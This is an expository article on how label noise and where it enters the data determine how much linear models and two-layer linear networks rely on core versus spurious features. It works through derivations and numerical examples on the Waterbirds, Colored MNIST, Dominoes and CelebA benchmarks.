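# Spurious correlations and feature learning under label noise in linear models

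## Core features, spurious features and where label noise enters

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in some other setting. The usual example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of trees, so a program that uses only the background gets most photographs right but misclassifies a gull in a forest. Researchers can only measure how much most models rely on the bird and how much on the background, but they can calculate it for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The result depends on how noisy each cue is and where the noise enters.

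In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned this example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water scenes, 95% of the landbirds onto land scenes, and the rest onto the opposite background. *SAGE* (2026), which still uses the dataset, gives the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

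The bird is the *core feature*, whose relation to the label is the same in training and at test. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes or vanishes at test. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) defines a feature as core if the distribution of the label given the feature is the same in both environments, and as spurious otherwise. By this definition, a core feature can be a mediocre predictor, as long as it is equally mediocre in both environments, and much of what follows depends on this.

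In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. Such a difference between training and test data is called a *distribution shift*. The relevant shift here is always a change in how the spurious feature relates to the label.

The standard way to train a model is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Minimising the average does little to stop the model from relying on the background, because only 240 of the 4,795 training images have a background that points to the wrong label. Those 240 are the *minority group*. To expose failures on such images, researchers group the test images by label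 and spurious feature and report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any group. With ordinary ERM, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. They weighted the average by the training proportions, so waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of it, and a model that misclassified all of them would lose only about one percentage point.

### Linear predictors and a network with two layers

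A *linear predictor* f(x) = xw multiplies each number in the input row x by the matching weight in the column w and adds up the results. If one block of x describes the bird and another the background, w splits into the same two blocks, and the background weights directly measure how much the output depends on the background.

*Squared loss*, (f(x) − y)², suits labels that are numbers and often allows an exact solution for the best weights. *Logistic loss*, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) for labels y = ±1, suits classification. It keeps falling as the prediction moves further to the correct side of zero, but never reaches zero.

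In the *two-layer linear network* f(x) = xWb, the matrix W turns the input x into m new numbers, and the column b weights those numbers. Wb is a single column of weights, so the network can compute only what a linear predictor can. It is worth studying because it has a *representation*, xW, separate from its last layer. In an ordinary neural network, the representation is what the network computes just before its last linear layer.

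*Last-layer retraining* keeps the representation and fits a new b, usually on data where the spurious correlation is weak or absent. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it for this problem in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They called their version Deep Feature Reweighting and got good results on the common benchmarks. As Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, the method can work only if ERM has put the core feature into the representation and the problem is in the last layer's weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes that condition as highly nontrivial and lacking theoretical justification. The two-layer linear network is about the simplest setting for checking it.

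### The data model of Ye, Zou and Zhang

Ye and colleagues split each input into a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂ and generate the data in a fixed order. The core part comes first, from any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix (roughly, no core coordinate is redundant). The label comes next:

y = x₁β + ε_core

Here β is a column of length one that picks out the direction in x₁ that matters, and ε_core is random, with mean zero and variance η_core². This is the *core noise*, the part of the recorded label that the core feature cannot predict. The spurious part comes last, and in training it comes from the label:

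x₂ = yγ + ε_spu (training)

x₂ = ε_spu (test)

The direction γ also has length one. ε_spu is the *spurious noise*, the randomness in the link between the recorded label and the spurious feature, with variance η_spu² in each coordinate. In classification tasks, noise flips labels instead of shifting their values, so η_core and η_spu stand for flip rates.

For example, suppose x₁β = 2 and ε_core = 0.5, so the label is 2.5. If the background is a single number and ε_spu = −0.1, the background value in training is 2.4, which is closer to the label than the core value of 2. At test, the same ε_spu gives a background of −0.1, which is unrelated to the label.

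Substituting the label equation into the training equation gives

x₂ = (x₁β)γ + ε_core γ + ε_spu

and the middle term is the one to watch. The spurious feature contains exactly the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict. A predictor that uses both parts can therefore reach a lower training loss than one restricted to x₁, and ERM puts some weight on the background whenever core noise is present, in an amount that depends on the relative size of the two noises. At test the best predictor gives x₂ no weight at all and outputs x₁β. What remains is an average loss of η_core²/2 (Ye and colleagues use half the squared error), and no amount of training removes it. They also assume that the core signal is strong: β lies among directions in which x₁ varies more than either noise does. So when the core feature loses out in this model, a faint signal is not the reason.

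The model extends an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In that example, X₁ is a Gaussian variable, Y is X₁ plus Gaussian noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Ye and colleagues let the core feature have any distribution with an invertible covariance, give both features many dimensions, and set the two noise levels separately. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a test environment to replace X₂ with anything, such as a constant of one million, so any nonzero weight on X₂ can produce an unbounded error. Ye and colleagues use a milder shift that removes the label's contribution to x₂ but leaves noise of the usual size, so a small weight on x₂ adds only a small error.

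It is debatable whether labels come from core features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two invented students, one of whom argues that in most supervised learning the picture leads to the label, since people write the label after seeing the picture. The other gives the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from the picture. The dispute matters less for the linear results. According to Ye and colleagues, their theorems also hold when the label produces both features, because this changes only the covariance of x₁.

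### Three places where noise can enter

Noise can enter the label before the spurious feature exists. As a chain:

bird → (error) → recorded label → background

In the model of Ye and colleagues, core noise works as if a museum curator identified a stuffed bird, sometimes wrongly, and a carpenter then built a display to match the curator's label. If the curator mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the carpenter puts it in front of a painted lake. A photograph of the display then has a wrong label and a background that agrees with it. Core noise can arise even when the label is correct, because information missing from the input also amounts to label noise, as Qiao and Low (2024) note in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. If dusk hides the shape of a duck labeled "waterbird", the visible bird cannot predict the label, but the lake behind it still can.

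Spurious noise sits one step further along:

bird → recorded label → (error) → background

Noise can also affect only the spurious feature. In a photo of a gull in a car park, the label is correct and the bird is in plain view, but the background suggests the wrong label. The more such examples there are, the less ERM gains from putting weight on the background, so this noise favours the core feature. The 5% of Waterbirds training images with mismatched backgrounds are noise of this kind.

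*Independent label noise* comes after both features are in place, and here the chain forks:

bird → true label → background

true label → (error) → recorded label

If a volunteer mislabels a photograph of a heron at a pond, neither the heron nor the pond changes. In the symbols above, x₂ would be (x₁β)γ + ε_spu, which does not include the labelling error. Qiao and Low study this case. They start from clean data in which the core feature separates the classes perfectly, then change each label with a fixed probability. Wrong labels are fairly common in real data. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) finds them on 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection that many vision models train on. Real errors are seldom purely random, though, so the fixed probability is an idealisation. In the class "kit fox", the name of one species, 92% of the images show young foxes of other species,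 because "kit" is also the word for any young fox, so those errors depend on the animal's age.

Where label errors enter can change which feature better predicts the recorded label. Suppose the bird always matches the true label, the background matches the label it is generated from 95% of the time, and 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. If the errors enter before the background is generated, the background matches the recorded label 95% of the time and the bird only 90%, so the background is the better predictor. If the errors enter afterwards, the bird still matches 90% of the time, but the background matches only 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Independent errors that enter afterwards raise both the core noise and the spurious noise, and as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, they can't make the background a better predictor than a bird that started out perfect. If they increase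 the weight on the background, they must do so in some other way.

That route also needs *nuisance features*, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. Qiao and Low include many more of them than there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a similar layout, with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and a variable number of noise coordinates. Ye and colleagues assume unlimited data, and their data model has no nuisance features. These features matter only in finite samples, where inputs that are independent of the label in the population can still correlate with it by chance, as *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes.

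### Four benchmarks

Most experiments in this area use one or more of the datasets below. "Agreement" is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the recorded label.

| Benchmark | Core feature | Spurious feature | Agreement in training | Agreement at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digit, 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green ink | 80% and 90%, in two training sets | 10% |
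| Dominoes | Usually a photograph of a car or a truck | Handwritten 0 or 1 | 95%, 99% or 100% (Kirichenko and colleagues); 80% to 100% (Ye and colleagues) | 50% |
| Waterbirds | Bird | Land or water background | 95% | 50% |
| CelebA | Hair colour, blond or not | Gender | 55% overall; 94% among blond faces | 50% overall; 93% among blond faces |

Colored MNIST, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, contains two of the noises. They assign a label from the digit, flip it with probability 0.25 to get the recorded label, and then choose the ink colour from the recorded label, with error probability 0.2 in one training set and 0.1 in the other. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) represents the same steps as a causal network in which the learner observes only the coloured image and the recorded label. The label flips are core noise, since the colour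 follows the recorded label, and the colour errors are spurious noise. The digit therefore agrees with the recorded label 75% of the time, while the colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets. At test time the relation between colour and label reverses, which is a harsher change than in the linear model, where the relation only disappears.

Dominoes images have two halves stacked one above the other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the original version by joining a handwritten 0 to a car and a handwritten 1 to a truck, with both halves perfectly predictive. Kirichenko and colleagues turned the digit into a spurious feature by breaking the pairing at test time, and added easier versions with clothing or other digits as the core half. Ye and colleagues vary the noise in each half from 0 to 20% in five-point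 steps, giving 25 combinations. They flip labels separately within the photographs and within the digits, then join halves whose labels agree after flipping. Of the four benchmarks, Dominoes follows their linear model most closely.

Waterbirds already contains unintended label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of species labels are wrong in the photograph collection behind it, though confusing one sparrow with another does no harm here because both are landbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. Sagawa and colleagues chose backgrounds to suit the labels, so most of these birds presumably appear in front of water. After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed pictures with several birds, plain ERM reached a worst-group accuracy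 of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. Some of that gain may not come from the corrected labels, because the 60% is from another group's training run and the cleaning also removed confusing images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on corrected labels, while Hill and colleagues keep the uncorrected ones, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

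To add core noise to Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues flip equal numbers of labels among images with matching and mismatched backgrounds. Each flip in the first group creates a mismatch and each flip in the second removes one, so labels and backgrounds still agree in 95% of images. At 10% noise, their highest setting, this means flipping the label of every mismatched image. Every bird originally on the wrong background then has a label that agrees with the background, and every remaining mismatch is a labelling error. The two noises are therefore strongly dependent at this setting, whereas in the linear model they are independent.

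CelebA, a set of 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, fits the template least well. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, because 71,629 of them show women who are not blond. The correlation is strong only among blond people, of whom 1,387 are men and 22,880 are women. Hill and colleagues count the smaller group within each hair colour as a minority, which includes 66,874 non-blond men even though gender predicts their label correctly. If the minority is instead defined as the images where gender predicts the wrong label, it consists of the blond men and all the non-blond women, about 45% of the training set. Ye and colleagues avoid this by dropping non-blond women until gender disagrees with the label in 6% of the images of each hair colour. Unlike the Waterbirds test set, CelebA's has nearly the same skew as its training set, so average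 accuracy barely reflects any shift. Evaluation therefore depends on worst-group accuracy, which is usually determined by the 180 test images of blond men.

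## How noise sets the weights when data are unlimited

With unlimited training data, chance patterns average out, and the weights with the smallest average loss depend only on how the features and labels arise. For squared loss, statisticians call the resulting method *least squares*, and in the data model of Ye and colleagues it has an exact solution. The core feature gets the share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

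and the spurious feature gets the remaining 1 − α. Each feature's share grows with the other feature's noise. Equal noises split the weight evenly, and as long as the spurious noise is finite, the background gets no weight only if the core noise is exactly zero.

### Deriving the split

If w₁ and w₂ are a linear predictor's weights on the core and spurious parts of the input, its error on a training example is

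x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ − y

In training, x₂ = yγ + ε_spu. Substitute that, and write s for γ·w₂, the fraction of the label that the predictor takes from the spurious feature. The error becomes

x₁w₁ − (1 − s)y + ε_spu w₂

The spurious feature supplies s of the label along with some noise, which leaves the core feature to supply the other 1 − s. Next, substitute the label equation, y = x₁β + ε_core:

x₁(w₁ − (1 − s)β) − (1 − s)ε_core + ε_spu w₂

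These three terms are uncorrelated, because each noise has mean zero and is independent of x₁ and of the other noise. For uncorrelated terms of this kind, the average square of the sum is the sum of the average squares. Writing E for an average over the data and |w₂| for the length of w₂, the mean squared error is therefore

E[(x₁(w₁ − (1 − s)β))²] + (1 − s)²η_core² + |w₂|²η_spu²

Setting w₁ = (1 − s)β makes the first term zero. In the last term, |w₂| can't be smaller than the size of s, because γ has length one (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). It reaches that minimum when w₂ = sγ, which means the predictor ignores every direction of the background that has nothing to do with the label. That leaves a function of one number:

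(1 − s)²η_core² + s²η_spu²

Its slope is zero where (1 − s)η_core² = sη_spu², so s = η_core²/(η_core² + η_spu²) and 1 − s = α. The best weights are w₁ = αβ and w₂ = (1 − α)γ, and the smallest possible training error is

η_core²η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

Ye and colleagues report half this value, but all errors below are full mean squared errors unless the text gives another convention.

The proof doesn't require Gaussian noise or the strong core signal that Ye and colleagues assume for later results. It also covers the two-layer linear network f(x) = xWb. They prove that gradient training finds this minimum if the product Wb stays away from zero during training, with the network's excess training loss shrinking at least as fast as 1/t, where t is training time. Least squares also makes exactly the same predictions when each pixel mixes the bird and the background, as long as some linear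 map can undo the mixing.

### Averaging two readings of the label

The formula for α is *inverse-variance weighting*, an old rule for combining measurements. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The most accurate weighted average weights each reading in proportion to one over its error variance. The weights here are 1 and ¼, which become 80% and 20% when scaled to sum to one.

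In the data model, x₁β is one reading of the label, with error −ε_core, and x₂·γ is another, with error ε_spu·γ. Inverse-variance weighting gives the core reading a share of

(1/η_core²) / (1/η_core² + 1/η_spu²)

which equals α after multiplying top and bottom by η_core²η_spu². The training error follows the same rule: one over the combined error is the sum of one over each noise variance. A second reading therefore always lowers the error, however poor it is.

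α does not depend on the strength of the core signal, meaning how widely the bird's features vary and how much the label changes with them. The spread of x₁ enters the error only through the first term of the derivation, and the best w₁ makes that term zero whatever the spread is. A strong core signal makes the labels vary more, but the background copies the labels, so it carries the stronger signal too, and the two readings differ only in their errors.

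*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a numerical example in which the core feature and the core noise have the same variance, σ², and the spurious noise has variance 1. The regression weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the core feature and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the spurious one, as the formula predicts. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The core feature's variance is twice as large in the second environment, but its weight falls from 0.091 to 0.048 because the core noise variance also doubles. When the two environments are pooled in equal parts, the core noise variance averages 15, so ERM puts 1/16 of the weight on the core feature and 15/16 on the spurious one. A regression on the core feature alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments.

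Signal strength can still affect the weights if the label produces the core feature, so that x₁ = y + noise. In that case, the η_core² in the formula is the variance of y that remains after observing x₁. With label variance V and noise variance a, this is Va/(V + a), which depends on V. Signal strength therefore drops out only when η_core² stays fixed as V changes.

### Two cases with the same training error

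One example uses scalar features with mean zero and a core signal x₁β of variance 1. With low core noise, the noise variance is 0.1 for the core and 0.4 for the spurious feature. With high core noise, these values are swapped.

α = 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 (low core noise)

α = 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2 (high core noise)

The training errors are

0.8² × 0.1 + 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.064 + 0.016 = 0.08 (low core noise)

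0.2² × 0.4 + 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.016 + 0.064 = 0.08 (high core noise)

The two minimum errors are equal because the formula treats the two noises symmetrically. Neither training error nor error on fresh data of the same kind can distinguish the two models, even though one puts four fifths of its weight on the bird and the other puts four fifths on the background. But using the background reduces the error much more when core noise is high. A predictor restricted to the core feature would have a training error of 0.1 with low core noise and 0.4 with high core noise, so adding the background cuts the error by 0.02 in the first setting and by 0.32 in the second.

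Now suppose that at test the background loses its relation to the label, so x₂ is only ε_spu. The predictor still expects the background to supply 1 − α of the label. Its error is −(1 − α)x₁β − ε_core + (1 − α)ε_spu, and with S for the variance of the core signal, the mean square is

(1 − α)²(S + η_spu²) + η_core²

0.2² × 1.4 + 0.1 = 0.056 + 0.1 = 0.156 (low core noise)

0.8² × 1.1 + 0.4 = 0.704 + 0.4 = 1.104 (high core noise)

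Most of the error comes from the missing part of the signal. With high core noise, the predictor outputs only a fifth of x₁β, which adds 0.64 to the error, while the background noise it lets in adds just 0.064. Signal strength had no effect on the weights, but it does affect the error. With S = 10 instead of 1, the error with high core noise would be 6.864.

If the correlation reverses at test, so that x₂ = −y + ε_spu, the background pushes the prediction the wrong way. The error is then −2(1 − α)x₁β − (2 − α)ε_core + (1 − α)ε_spu, and its mean square is

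0.16 + 1.2² × 0.1 + 0.016 = 0.32 (low core noise)

2.56 + 1.8² × 0.4 + 0.064 = 3.92 (high core noise)

| Mean squared error | Low core noise (α = 0.8) | High core noise (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Test, background unrelated to label | 0.156 | 1.104 |
| Test, correlation reversed | 0.32 | 3.92 |
| Core feature only, any of these settings | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.1 | 1.4 |

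With low core noise, the ERM predictor remains far better than a constant guess even when the spurious correlation reverses. With high core noise, it is only somewhat better than a constant guess when the correlation disappears, and has nearly three times the error of a constant guess when the correlation reverses.

### The same noise in a different place

All of this assumes that the background copies the recorded label, including its errors. When each feature is a single number, a standard identity shows what happens otherwise. Regressing y on x₁ alone leaves one residual, and regressing x₂ on x₁ alone leaves another. The least-squares weight on x₂ is the covariance of these two residuals divided by the variance of the x₂ residual. The weight therefore depends on what x₂ adds to x₁ in predicting the label, however strongly x₂ correlates with the label by itself.

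When the background copies the label, the residuals are ε_core and ε_core + ε_spu. Their covariance is η_core², and the second residual has variance η_core² + η_spu². The ratio of the covariance to this variance is 1 − α, as before.

If the background follows the clean signal, so that x₂ = x₁β + ε_spu, the part of it that x₁ does not explain is ε_spu. This noise is uncorrelated with ε_core, so the weight on the background is zero, however large the core noise is and however well the background predicts the label. The background is a noisy copy of x₁β, which the predictor can already compute from x₁.

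In an intermediate case, the background follows only the error, so x₂ = ε_core + ε_spu. This could happen if a hidden cause, such as a particular photographer's habits, affects both the labelling mistakes and the scenery. The leftovers are the same as when the background copies the whole label, so the background's weight is again 1 − α. But this background is uncorrelated with the core signal, so the core weight stays at 1. The table gives the results for high core noise.

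| What the background follows | Core weight | Background weight | Training error | Test error, background unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.104 |
| Label error only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.464 |
| Clean signal | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the core weight is intact, a background weight of 0.8 raises the test error by only 0.064 above the best possible value, instead of 0.704. Judging a model by its spurious weight alone can therefore be misleading.

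*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinctions in a more general linear model. It shows that ERM converges to a predictor that uses only the core feature if the spurious feature is independent of the label noise. If the spurious feature follows the label or shares a hidden cause with the label noise, ERM keeps using it even with infinite data.

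Ahuja and colleagues also built versions of Colored MNIST to match. In one version, they gave digits random colours, then kept most pairs in which colour and digit class agreed and discarded most of the others. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, but the digit fully determined the label, so colour gave no further information about it. On this version, ERM did about as well as a method designed to ignore colour. ERM did poorly at every data size they tried, from 1,000 to 60,000 images, on the original version, where colour follows the flipped label, and on two versions where colour partly or wholly follows the flips themselves.

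In the version where colour follows only the flips, unlike in the linear model, colour is uncorrelated with the label when the two classes are equally common. It only indicates whether to reverse the label suggested by the digit. A predictor that adds a digit score to a colour score can't use that information, but the trained model apparently learned to, since its test error was about 70%, worse than guessing.

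### Flips that come after both features

For independent label noise, the calculation is shorter still. Let the labels be ±1 and flip each one with probability η after the features are in place. Least-squares weights depend on the labels only through the average product of each feature with the label. A fraction 1 − η of the examples contributes to that average as before, and a fraction η contributes with the opposite sign, so every average product shrinks by the same factor:

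(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

Every weight also shrinks by this factor, so the ratio between core and spurious weights doesn't change. With 10% flips, each weight falls to 80% of its clean value and every prediction keeps its sign. If the labels are numbers and the noise is an independent error with mean zero added to them, the weights don't shrink at all, because the error is uncorrelated with every feature.

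In the earlier example of a perfect bird, a 95% reliable background and 10% wrong labels, the weights depend on whether the label errors come before or after the background is set. With equally common classes and everything coded as ±1, least squares gives the bird a weight of 0.8 and the background 0 when the errors come after the background. When the same 10% errors come before the background, the bird gets 0.32 and the background 0.67.

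Qiao and Low prove a counterpart for classification with cross-entropy loss (logistic loss is its two-class form). With infinite data and a flip rate η below one half, a classifier that assigns probability 1 − η to the true class of every example minimises the expected loss and makes the best possible decisions. Their argument treats each input separately, so it applies only to models flexible enough to output that probability for every input. When data are limited, independent flips push a linear classifier towards the spurious feature, but only because the classifier has to memorise the wrong labels.

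### Colored MNIST as a sum of evidence

Classification needs slightly different arithmetic, and Colored MNIST is simple enough to work through completely. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. When the two training sets are combined in equal parts, the digit bit matches the recorded label 75% of the time and the colour bit matches it 85%. The two bits are independent given the recorded label, because the colour depends only on that label.

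For independent clues, the natural unit of evidence is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds from independent clues add up, and with unlimited data and equally common classes, logistic loss gives each clue exactly its log-odds as a weight:

digit: ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10

colour: ln(0.85/0.15) = ln 5.67 = 1.73

When the digit and colour agree, the total is 2.83 and the predicted class is right with probability 17/18, or 94%. When they disagree, colour outweighs the digit by 0.64, and the class colour indicates is right 65% of the time. The classifier therefore predicts the class colour indicates on every image, and the digit changes only how confident the prediction is.

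Squared loss gives the same result. Kamath and colleagues give the best predictions as ±0.889 when the bits agree and ±0.308 when they disagree, always with the sign of the colour. These values match the probabilities above (for instance, 2 × 17/18 − 1 = 0.889) and correspond to weights of 0.29 on the digit and 0.60 on colour.

In the test data, colour matches the label in only 10% of images, so this classifier is wrong on the other 90%. Kamath and colleagues, who also halve the squared loss, report a test loss of 0.985 for it, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor that uses only the digit and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

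The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM came fairly close to a pure colour rule. It got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% at test, while the colour rule would get 85% and 10%. No rule based only on the digit and colour bits can beat 85% in training, so the network presumably memorised some individual images. Its 17.1% at test means that its predictions followed the digit rather than the colour at least occasionally.

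A spurious weight can also leave accuracy unchanged. Kamath and colleagues consider a second setting in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets. The log-odds are 2.20 for the digit and 1.24 for colour, so the classifier follows the digit whenever the two disagree. When the colour correlation is reversed at test, accuracy stays at 90%, the same as using the digit alone. But the classifier still uses colour, which raises its loss (half the squared error) to about 0.30, against 0.18 for the digit alone. (Kamath and colleagues print 0.28, but the predictions they list give 0.30.) In regression, the harm grows smoothly as α falls, whereas the accuracy of a classifier with two binary clues drops in a single jump when colour's weight exceeds the digit's.

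Colour could instead be assigned from the true class, with the same 15% error, before 25% of the labels are flipped. The digImages and the rate of label errors are unchanged, so the digit still agrees with the recorded label 75% of the time. Colour agrees 67.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25), so colour alone is still a useful clue. But once the true class is known from the digit, colour carries no information about whether the label was flipped. The log-odds weights are therefore 1.10 for the digit and 0 for colour.

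### When the core feature itself is hard to read

The weight on colour is zero only if the core feature is perfectly visible to the model. If some digits are illegible, colour helps to identify the true class and regains some weight, even though labelling errors never change the colour.

Statisticians have studied this problem for a long time under the names *measurement error* and *errors in variables*. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, summarise the classical result for linear regression and cite Frisch's work of 1934 for it. Suppose the outcome depends on a quantity z, but the regression sees only z plus independent noise. With a single predictor, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by

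variance of z / (variance of z + variance of the noise)

If the noise in a feature has the same variance as the feature itself, the fitted slope is half its true value, and more data won't correct this *attenuation*. Khani and Liang point out that noise in the outcome doesn't shrink the slope when data are unlimited, which is the same result as for independent label errors.

When a second predictor also correlates with z, it picks up part of the weight that the noisy predictor loses. In the earlier case, the background follows the clean signal, which has variance 1. If the core feature is now measured with error of variance 0.1 and the spurious noise has variance 0.4, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 0.74 and the background 0.19. With an exact measurement of the core feature, the weights would be 1 and 0. Swapping the two variances swaps the weights, and label noise does not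 affect them.

Khani and Liang apply this to differences between groups of people. In their setup, the outcome is an exact linear function of a hidden quantity, such as a student's real knowledge. The predictor's input is a noisy version of that quantity, such as an exam score, with the same amount of noise for everyone. The input may also include the student's group. Group membership has no effect on the outcome, so its weight would be zero if the scores were exact.

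In the paper's worked example, the groups have average knowledge of 1 and 4, and the lower-scoring group is twice as large. (One sentence of the paper reverses the sizes, but its calculations match the sizes given here.) The noise variance is 1 and the average variance within the groups is 2/3. Without group membership, the weight on the score is 8/11 (0.73). This shrinks predictions towards the overall average, so the predictor underestimates the higher-scoring group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the other by 0.27. If the predictor also uses group membership, the paper's formula gives a weight of 0.4 on the score and 1.8 on membership. The average error within each group is then zero, but two students with the same knowledge get predictions 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups.

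Group membership acts here much like a background in Waterbirds. It improves predictions on the training population by making up for what the noisy feature lacks, but makes them worse when the population changes. Suppose the two groups later have the same average knowledge. The gap in average error between the groups disappears at once if the model doesn't use group membership, but if it does, the full gap of 1.8 between the groups' predictions becomes error. Khani and Liang show that this gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of batches from the new population added to the training data.

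They tested the idea on records of crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school students' grades, where the linear assumptions need not hold. As they added noise to every other feature, the weight on group membership rose wherever the groups had different averages. It did not rise in the law school data when the groups were men and women, whose averages were nearly the same. This supports the mechanism, but because they added the noise themselves, the experiment cannot show how much of a real model's reliance on group membership comes from noise already in the data.

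Reading errors may also matter for Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%. Zero core noise would give α = 1 and no weight on the background, yet the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues got only 60% accuracy on the worst group. The dataset's few wrong labels and limited size could explain part of that, but a network can also misread the bird. Suppose it reads the bird correctly 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds are then 3.48 for the bird and 2.94 for the background, so the best classifier follows the bird when the two disagree. At 94%, the bird's log-odds fall to 2.75, and the best classifier for the training distribution follows the background whenever they disagree, even if every label is correct.

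## What happens when a linear classifier memorises flipped labels

With unlimited data, independent label flips average out. They shrink every least-squares weight by the same factor, so the relative weights on bird and background don't change. A classifier with more weights than training examples can fit each wrong label individually, and the flips can then change which feature it relies on.

### Nuisance features and the smallest-norm solution

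In a photograph, the nuisance features might be the exact pattern of ripples behind a duck. In the linear models, they are independent Gaussian numbers. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to each other. With 3,000 nuisance features, the cosine of the angle between two examples' nuisance vectors is typically about 0.02, so each vector can be used to identify its example.

A linear classifier can memorise an example through its nuisance vector z, which is nearly unique to that example. Let s be the squared length of z and y = ±1 the example's recorded label, and define the *margin* as y times the classifier's score. Adding (t/s)·yz to the nuisance weights raises this example's margin by t and hardly changes any other score. It also adds about t²/s to the squared length, or squared *norm*, of the weights. A test image has a new nuisance vector, so memorising one training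 example has little effect on the test image's score.

A classifier *interpolates* when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. With enough nuisance features, many weight vectors interpolate, some using the bird and some the background. They all fit the training labels equally well, so which one the classifier learns depends on the training algorithm.

Gradient descent is biased towards small-norm solutions. For squared loss, every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain one too. The only interpolating solution of that form is the one with the smallest norm. With logistic loss, the weights grow forever, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Qiao and Low take this result from a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. The direction converges slowly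 because the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 14 after a million steps.

### Counting the examples to memorise

Qiao and Low compare two classifiers that both interpolate. One uses only the core and nuisance features, and the other only the spurious and nuisance features. With n training examples, flip rate η, and a spurious feature that matches the true label in a fraction γ of them, the core classifier has to memorise the flipped examples:

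ηn

The spurious classifier has to memorise every example whose recorded label disagrees with the background. These are the flipped majority examples and the unflipped minority examples:

γηn + (1 − γ)(1 − η)n = ηn + (1 − γ)(1 − 2η)n

For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the expected counts are:

| Flip rate η | Core classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
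| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The difference comes entirely from the ten minority examples. Flipping a majority label gives both classifiers one more example to memorise. Flipping a minority label makes that label agree with the background, so the core classifier has one more example to memorise and the spurious classifier has one fewer.

The core classifier never has more to memorise than the spurious one, so the counts alone can't make the background the better choice. Qiao and Low therefore assume that the core feature is more complex and needs larger weights. If C is the average cost of memorising an example, their Theorem 4.2 states that the core classifier has at least as large a norm as the spurious one, with high probability, when

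|core weights|² − |spurious weights|² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side leaves out the nuisance weights. Suppose C = 1 and the core weights add 7 units more to the norm than the spurious weights do. With clean labels, the core classifier has the smaller norm because memorising adds 10 units less to its norm than to the spurious classifier's. This difference falls to 7 units at η = 0.15, and above that rate the spurious classifier has the smaller norm. If both features need equally large weights, the condition fails at every flip rate below one half, as long as γ is below 1.

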